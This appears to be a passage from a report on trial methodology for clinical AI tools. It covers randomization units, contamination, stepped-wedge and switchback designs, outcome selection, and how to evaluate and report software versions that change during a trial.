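Most trials so far are far too small to detect rare harms. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 19 published trials, with a median of 335 participants. If half the participants in a trial of that size had the tool and none were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1.8%, by the rule of three.

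### Randomizing visits, clinicians or clinics

Randomizing visits is the most efficient option. At the start of each visit, the record system randomly shows or withholds the advice. Every clinician treats patients both with and without the tool, so differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out. The drawback is *contamination*, in which clinicians apply what they learned from the tool in later visits without it.

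Randomizing clinicians keeps most of that learning in one group, which is why Agweyu and colleagues did it in the Kenyan trial. But clinicians can still learn from colleagues in the other group, and a patient may see clinicians from both.

Randomizing whole clinics or wards avoids most of this mixing and lets managers organize training around the tool. But a trial has fewer clinics than patients, so one unusual clinic can skew the result. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* describes a trial planned for 2026 and 2027 that randomizes hospital units to software that looks for misplaced tubes and collapsed lungs. Before randomizing, the trial will group units by how often they use ventilators, to balance the risk of a collapsed lung.

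*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to choose the unit according to how the tool's effects spread between people. The cost of getting this wrong can be estimated. If patients in the comparison group get a share $c$ of the tool's benefit through contamination, the measured effect shrinks to $1-c$ of the true one, and the trial must grow by a factor of

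$$\frac{1}{(1-c)^2}$$

With the Kenyan trial's design effect of 1.5, randomizing visits would have needed fewer patients than randomizing clinicians as long as contamination stayed below 18%. With 1,000 patients per clinician instead of 90, the design effect would be 6.6 and the contamination limit would rise to 61%. Randomizing visits therefore becomes more attractive in longer trials, where each clinician sees more patients. But contamination also hides harm, so a trial meant to show that a tool is safe shouldn't accept much of it.

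### Why extra visits stop helping

At the Kenyan planners' ICC of about 0.0056, one clinician can contribute at most the equivalent of 178 independent patients, and 50 clinicians at most about 8,900. Thousands of visits with one clinician give a nearly exact estimate of that clinician's failure rate but no information about how the next clinician's rate will differ. The table applies this limit to different trials.

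| Clinicians per group | Visits per clinician | Visits per group | Design effect | Equivalent independent visits per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 4,500 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 500 | 25,000 | 3.8 | 6,600 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 29 | 8,600 |
| 600 | 2,600 | 1.56 million | 15.6 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 227 | 227,000 | 2.3 | 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 69 | 138,000 | 1.4 | 100,000 |

Detecting a one-fifth fall in deaths and admissions at Penda takes the equivalent of roughly 100,000 independent visits per group. That requires at least 562 clinicians per group, even with unlimited visits per clinician, and a realistic trial would need 1,000 or more.

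These numbers are probably too pessimistic for deaths and admissions, because rarer events usually have a smaller ICC. If clinicians' true rates vary around the average rate $p$ with a standard deviation of $k$ times that average, then

$$ICC=\frac{k^2\,p}{1-p}$$

An ICC of 0.0056 for a failure rate of 2% corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.5. If $k$ is the same for deaths and admissions, which affected about 0.35% of patients, the ICC falls to about 0.001. The minimum then drops from 562 clinicians per group to 97, and if each clinician had 1,000 visits, the trial would need about 200 per group. It would still need about four times as many clinicians as Penda employs. The value of $k$ for deaths and admissions is a guess, since the Kenyan trial recorded only 31 patients with either.

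On either assumption, researchers studying rare harms should recruit more clinicians before they extend the trial. If they can't, they can randomize visits and accept some contamination, or have each clinician work both with and without the tool.

### Rolling the tool out in random order

A hospital group that plans to install a tool at every site can still run a randomized trial. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, every site starts without the tool and switches to it on a randomly assigned date. Researchers compare each site's results with its own earlier results and with those of sites that don't have the tool yet.

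Hospitals often prefer this design because everyone gets the tool eventually and staff can install it in stages. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* cites staged installation as a reason for using the design in a trial of AI note-writing at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and clinics. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a planned nationwide version in Brazil, with cities as the units.

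In a staggered rollout, use of the tool increases over time, so the analysis must separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed over the same months. If the supplier updates the model during the rollout, it is also hard to tell whether a benefit comes from the newer version or from longer experience with the tool.

A stepped-wedge trial, VITAL-MD, should soon provide better evidence on DeepCARS, the software for predicting cardiac arrest that three South Korean hospitals studied without randomization. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Four other South Korean hospitals switched to the software in random order between April 2025 and March 2026, with a week's gap at each switch. The researchers expected to include about 72,700 patients and about 7,000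 of them to cross the alert threshold. The main outcome is cardiac arrest among patients who cross the threshold, and results are due in 2027.

VITAL-MD has two limitations that analysis can't fully overcome. Its four hospitals can switch to the software in only 24 different orders, so a test based only on the random order can't give a p-value below 1 in 24, or about 0.042. The planners also assumed that the software would cut cardiac arrests by 40%, while the earlier study found a 21% reduction on wards. By the usual formula, detecting a 21% reduction takes about four times as many patients as detecting a 40% reduction.

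Analyzing only flagged patients could also bias the result. If the software leads nurses to measure vital signs more often, more patients with mild problems may cross the threshold, which would lower the arrest rate among flagged patients even if the software prevented no arrests. The planned comparison of all patients, flagged or not, should help detect this.

Randomizing more units makes the design stronger. *Leveraging electronic medical records to evaluate a computerized decision support system* describes the HELP trial, which randomized 134 wards at five German university hospitals to software that supports the treatment of staphylococcal bloodstream infections. The record system held the randomization list, so only doctors on wards that had switched to the software could open it.

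Hospitals that already use a tool everywhere can run the same design in reverse. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* reports an Australian trial that withdrew bedside alarms from wards in stages and tested whether falls increased unacceptably. A hospital that had adopted an AI assistant without a trial could withdraw it the same way.

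### Switching the tool on and off

In a *switchback* trial, the same clinicians or hospitals alternate between periods with the tool and periods without it. The gain can be very large, because each clinician serves as their own comparison. If a clinician sees $m$ patients in each of two periods, the design effect is

$$1+(m-1)\times ICC-m\times IPC$$

where the IPC, or inter-period correlation, measures how alike patients of the same clinician are when they come in different periods. If clinicians' habits never changed, the IPC would equal the ICC and the design effect would be about 1. Suppose the IPC is 80% of the ICC. One clinician could then be worth up to about 890 independent patients in each group, compared with 178 in one group when clinicians stay put. Reaching the equivalent of 100,000 per group would take at least 113 clinicians in total, instead of 1,124.

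The drawback is again contamination, this time between periods. Clinicians may carry over what they learned from the tool, or do worse than usual in the weeks after it is switched off. A gap between periods helps with short-lived effects but not with lasting ones.

*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* sets out the protocol for a British trial that uses this design. Three groups of National Health Service sites turn fracture-detecting software on and off in alternate months for six months. Each group's starting state is random, except that all three can't start in the same one. That leaves only six possible schedules, so the result will depend heavily on assumptions about how months differ. Randomizing the state separately for each week would have given many more schedules.

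Alternation without randomization is a weaker design, although it can balance seasons and days of the week. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a department that showed doctors AI readings of heart tracings on alternate days in 2024. Staff could predict which days would have the tool, so they might have delayed a difficult decision until the next day, when it would be available, or called in help when it was off.

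### Encouraging clinicians at random

Sometimes everyone already has access and nobody is willing to take it away. Researchers can then randomly choose which clinicians get reminders or training that encourage them to use the tool. Suppose that encouraged clinicians use it in 70% of visits and others in 40%, and that reviewers find errors in 27% and 30% of visits. Dividing the difference in errors by the difference in use gives the effect of using the tool:

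$$\frac{30-27}{0.70-0.40}=10\ \text{points}$$

This estimate applies only to visits where encouragement determines whether the clinician uses the tool. It also assumes that encouragement never reduces use of the tool and affects patients only through that use. Penda's coaching would violate the last assumption, because it also taught clinicians to write their notes earlier and more fully.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) used the same calculation in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese retailer. The study gave randomly chosen agents access to an AI assistant and estimated its effect on those who used it because they had access. The closest example in medicine is *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, which assigns 181 American primary care practices to usual care, a flag on patients at higher risk of overdose, or the flag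 plus alerts that press clinicians to act. Comparing the last two groups will separate the effect of the flag from that of the alerts, which Penda's rollout couldn't do.

Encouragement trials are a poor way to study rare harms. In the example above, the difference between the groups is only 30% of the tool's full effect, so the trial needs about 11 times as many patients as one in which all of one group and none of the other used the tool.

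### Choosing an outcome that can settle the question

Studying high-risk patients reduces the number of patients needed more than any refinement of the trial design. The HELP trial's planners expected 30% of patients to die within 90 days and set a target of at least 2,700 patients. If patients' outcomes are independent, detecting a one-fifth fall from 30% takes about 850 patients per group, compared with about 100,000 per group for a one-fifth fall from 0.35%. The results apply only to the high-risk patients studied. A general assistant could be tested this way in newborns with a fever, for example, or adults with chest pain.

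A *composite* outcome counts a patient who has any of several events, which raises the event rate. It works best if the tool should change every component in the same direction. The Kenyan trial's composite included unplanned escalation of care, which a good assistant might increase. Five more early referrals per 1,000 patients would cancel out five prevented crises in the composite. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out events that the tool is supposed to cause, or by counting a referral only if reviewers judge that it came too late.

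Routine records can make a very large trial affordable. VITAL-MD does not recruit patients individually, so it can include everyone admitted to the wards. A primary care trial could link clinic records to hospital and death registers, which would capture outcomes for patients who sought care elsewhere and extend follow-up far beyond the 14 days in the Kenyan study. Linkage works only where registers are nearly complete and patients have a reliable identifier. Deaths are a more reliable outcome in these records than diagnoses, because an assistant can change which diagnoses clinicians record.

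Researchers who want to show that a tool is safe need to decide before the trial how much extra harm it must rule out. The Kenyan trial had no such margin. Whether a trial can rule out a given increase depends mostly on the number of harmful events. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase by a factor of $R$ when the tool makes no difference, each group needs about $15.7/(\ln R)^2$ events.

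| Increase to rule out | Events per group | Patients per group if 0.35% have the event |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 33 | 9,300 |
| 50% more | 95 | 27,000 |
| 20% more | 472 | 135,000 |

These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent. The Kenyan trial had only about 15 such events per group, and it narrowly ruled out a doubling only because its estimate happened to favour the tool. A doubling would mean 3.5 more deaths or admissions per 1,000 patients, an increase few clinics would consider safe.

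### Raters and funders

Where a trial must rely on ratings, reviewers should be blind to each note's length, style and group. One option is for someone who doesn't know the group to copy each visit's findings, diagnosis and treatment into a fixed form. Reviewers can then guess the group, to test whether the blinding worked. The form can contain details that the clinician recorded only because of an alert, so a sample of patients still needs a second examination.

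Audio recordings avoid some of the problems with notes. Decentrialz's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Model (LLM)-Enabled Nurse Treatment Planning* (2026) lists an Indian trial in which 672 patients each see a nurse using a language model and a doctor, in random order. Raters judge recordings of the visits without knowing which were with the nurse and which were with the doctor. The trial tests whether the nurse's care is not unacceptably worse than the doctor's. Every nurse uses the model, so the trial can't show how much the software contributes to the result.

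Funding matters most where researchers have choices to make, such as which events to count and when to stop. OpenAI helped analyse Penda's rollout, and staff of VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, helped write VITAL-MD's protocol. Any trial needs the supplier's cooperation, because the supplier controls the model and often the logs. But a funder with no stake in the product can pay for the work. People outside the supplier can hold the randomization list and the data, and publish the analysis plan before seeing any outcomes.

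### When the model changes faster than the trial

The usual objection to all these designs is that the software will be out of date before the results appear. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time from model release to publication for the 5,775 papers that named a model in the title or abstract. The median was 21 months for randomized trials and three months for preprints.

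They blame the choice of model more than the length of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs. However, a slow trial is more likely to end up with a discontinued model, so excluding those trials removes many of the slowest and weakens the argument. Only 22 trials remained in the comparison.

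Analysis, writing and review can take longer than recruitment. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks, until July 2025. The journal received the article in December and accepted it the following June, so these later steps took almost four times as long as enrolment. Posting the results as soon as the analysis was done would have shortened the delay without changing the trial.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a paper on school science, argues that a software update doesn't always create a new intervention, because the model and interface may change often while what the tool does for the pupil changes more slowly. By the same reasoning, a trial of AI Consult tests a class of tool, a system that checks notes and warns clinicians, whose model Penda can replace. Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend designing trials this way.

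An old trial result is a better guide to a new model's benefits than to its harms. If clinicians ignore good advice because they are busy, a better model won't change much, and the old result remains a fair guide. But a new model can make a kind of mistake the old one never made. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time and expect newer versions to perform better.

**Randomizing each update.** When a new version arrives, a clinic network can give it to a random half of its clinicians a few weeks before everyone else. Detecting a drop in treatment errors from 49% to 46% would take about 4,300 visits per group, before adjusting for the clustering of visits by clinician. Penda's clinics had about that many visits every few days to a week during the rollout. The main constraint is physician review time, since reading 8,600 notes at five minutes each would take more than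 700 hours.

Comparing versions of the tool with each other doesn't show whether it is better than no tool. Measuring that requires a control group of clinicians or visits without it. Limiting this group to 10% of patients lets most patients benefit if the tool works, but the trial then needs 2.8 times as many patients in total as it would with an even split.

*Platform trials* explains that a *platform trial* organises such comparisons under one master protocol, so researchers can add and remove treatments during the trial. Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Adaptive platform trials*, point out that separate trials would duplicate staff and systems and compete for the same patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, propose treating each new version of a model as a new group and retiring old versions. They propose this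 only for software that predicts risk, and say that language models need more because their answers to the same question can vary.

Several versions of an assistant can share one comparison group, so the trial needs fewer participants. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) did this on a small scale by randomizing 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to usual care. Two separate trials with groups of the same size would have needed about 80 more physicians. In a longer trial, researchers should compare each version's patients only with patients who joined the comparison group during the same months, because care changes over time.

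*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes trials in which the model keeps learning. It cites the precedent of early-phase drug trials, which have long used incoming results to update how they assign patients. Such a trial estimates the effect of running and maintaining the tool, which is what a hospital buys, but not the effect of any one version.

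**Bridging from an earlier trial.** *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing earlier trial data from patients whom the old and new versions would have flagged alike, and recruiting mainly patients whom only the new version flags. This cut enrolment by 46.6% in simulated trials of breast cancer screening. The reduction depends on how much the versions agree. Among the 5% of patients whom a newer model rated as highest risk, an older model picked out between 2.5% and 64.8%, depending on which two models were compared.

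The method also assumes that the patients, the outcomes and the care that follows a flag stay the same, and that clinicians follow the recommendation. Those conditions are hard to meet with a tool like AI Consult. Two versions of the tool can both show a red alert but give different advice. In the Kenyan trial, officers fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed.

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) use data from an old trial to work out the range of effects a new version of a model could have, allowing for clinicians to trust a more accurate model more. If the new version alerts for fewer patients, the old trial has data on similar patients with and without alerts. If it alerts for more, the old trial has no data on how the extra patients would fare with alerts, and the range can be too wide to be useful. They recommend including several models in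 the original trial, which also allows researchers to test some of the method's assumptions.

### Reporting which software was tested

None of these methods works if readers can't tell which version each patient's clinician used. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) extended CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials, to AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, this extension, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items covering the algorithm's version, how it is updated and how people interact with it.

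Trials do not consistently report which model version they tested. Of the 58 randomized trials in which Bin Tareaf and colleagues could identify a model, only half gave enough detail to establish the version, compared with 83% of studies that compared models directly. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the full text. Even the Kenyan trial, which followed CONSORT-AI, did not make clear which model officers used for the first patients. A log giving the date and time of every change to the model, the prompt and the alert thresholds would prevent this confusion and let later researchers work out which patients' data they can reuse.
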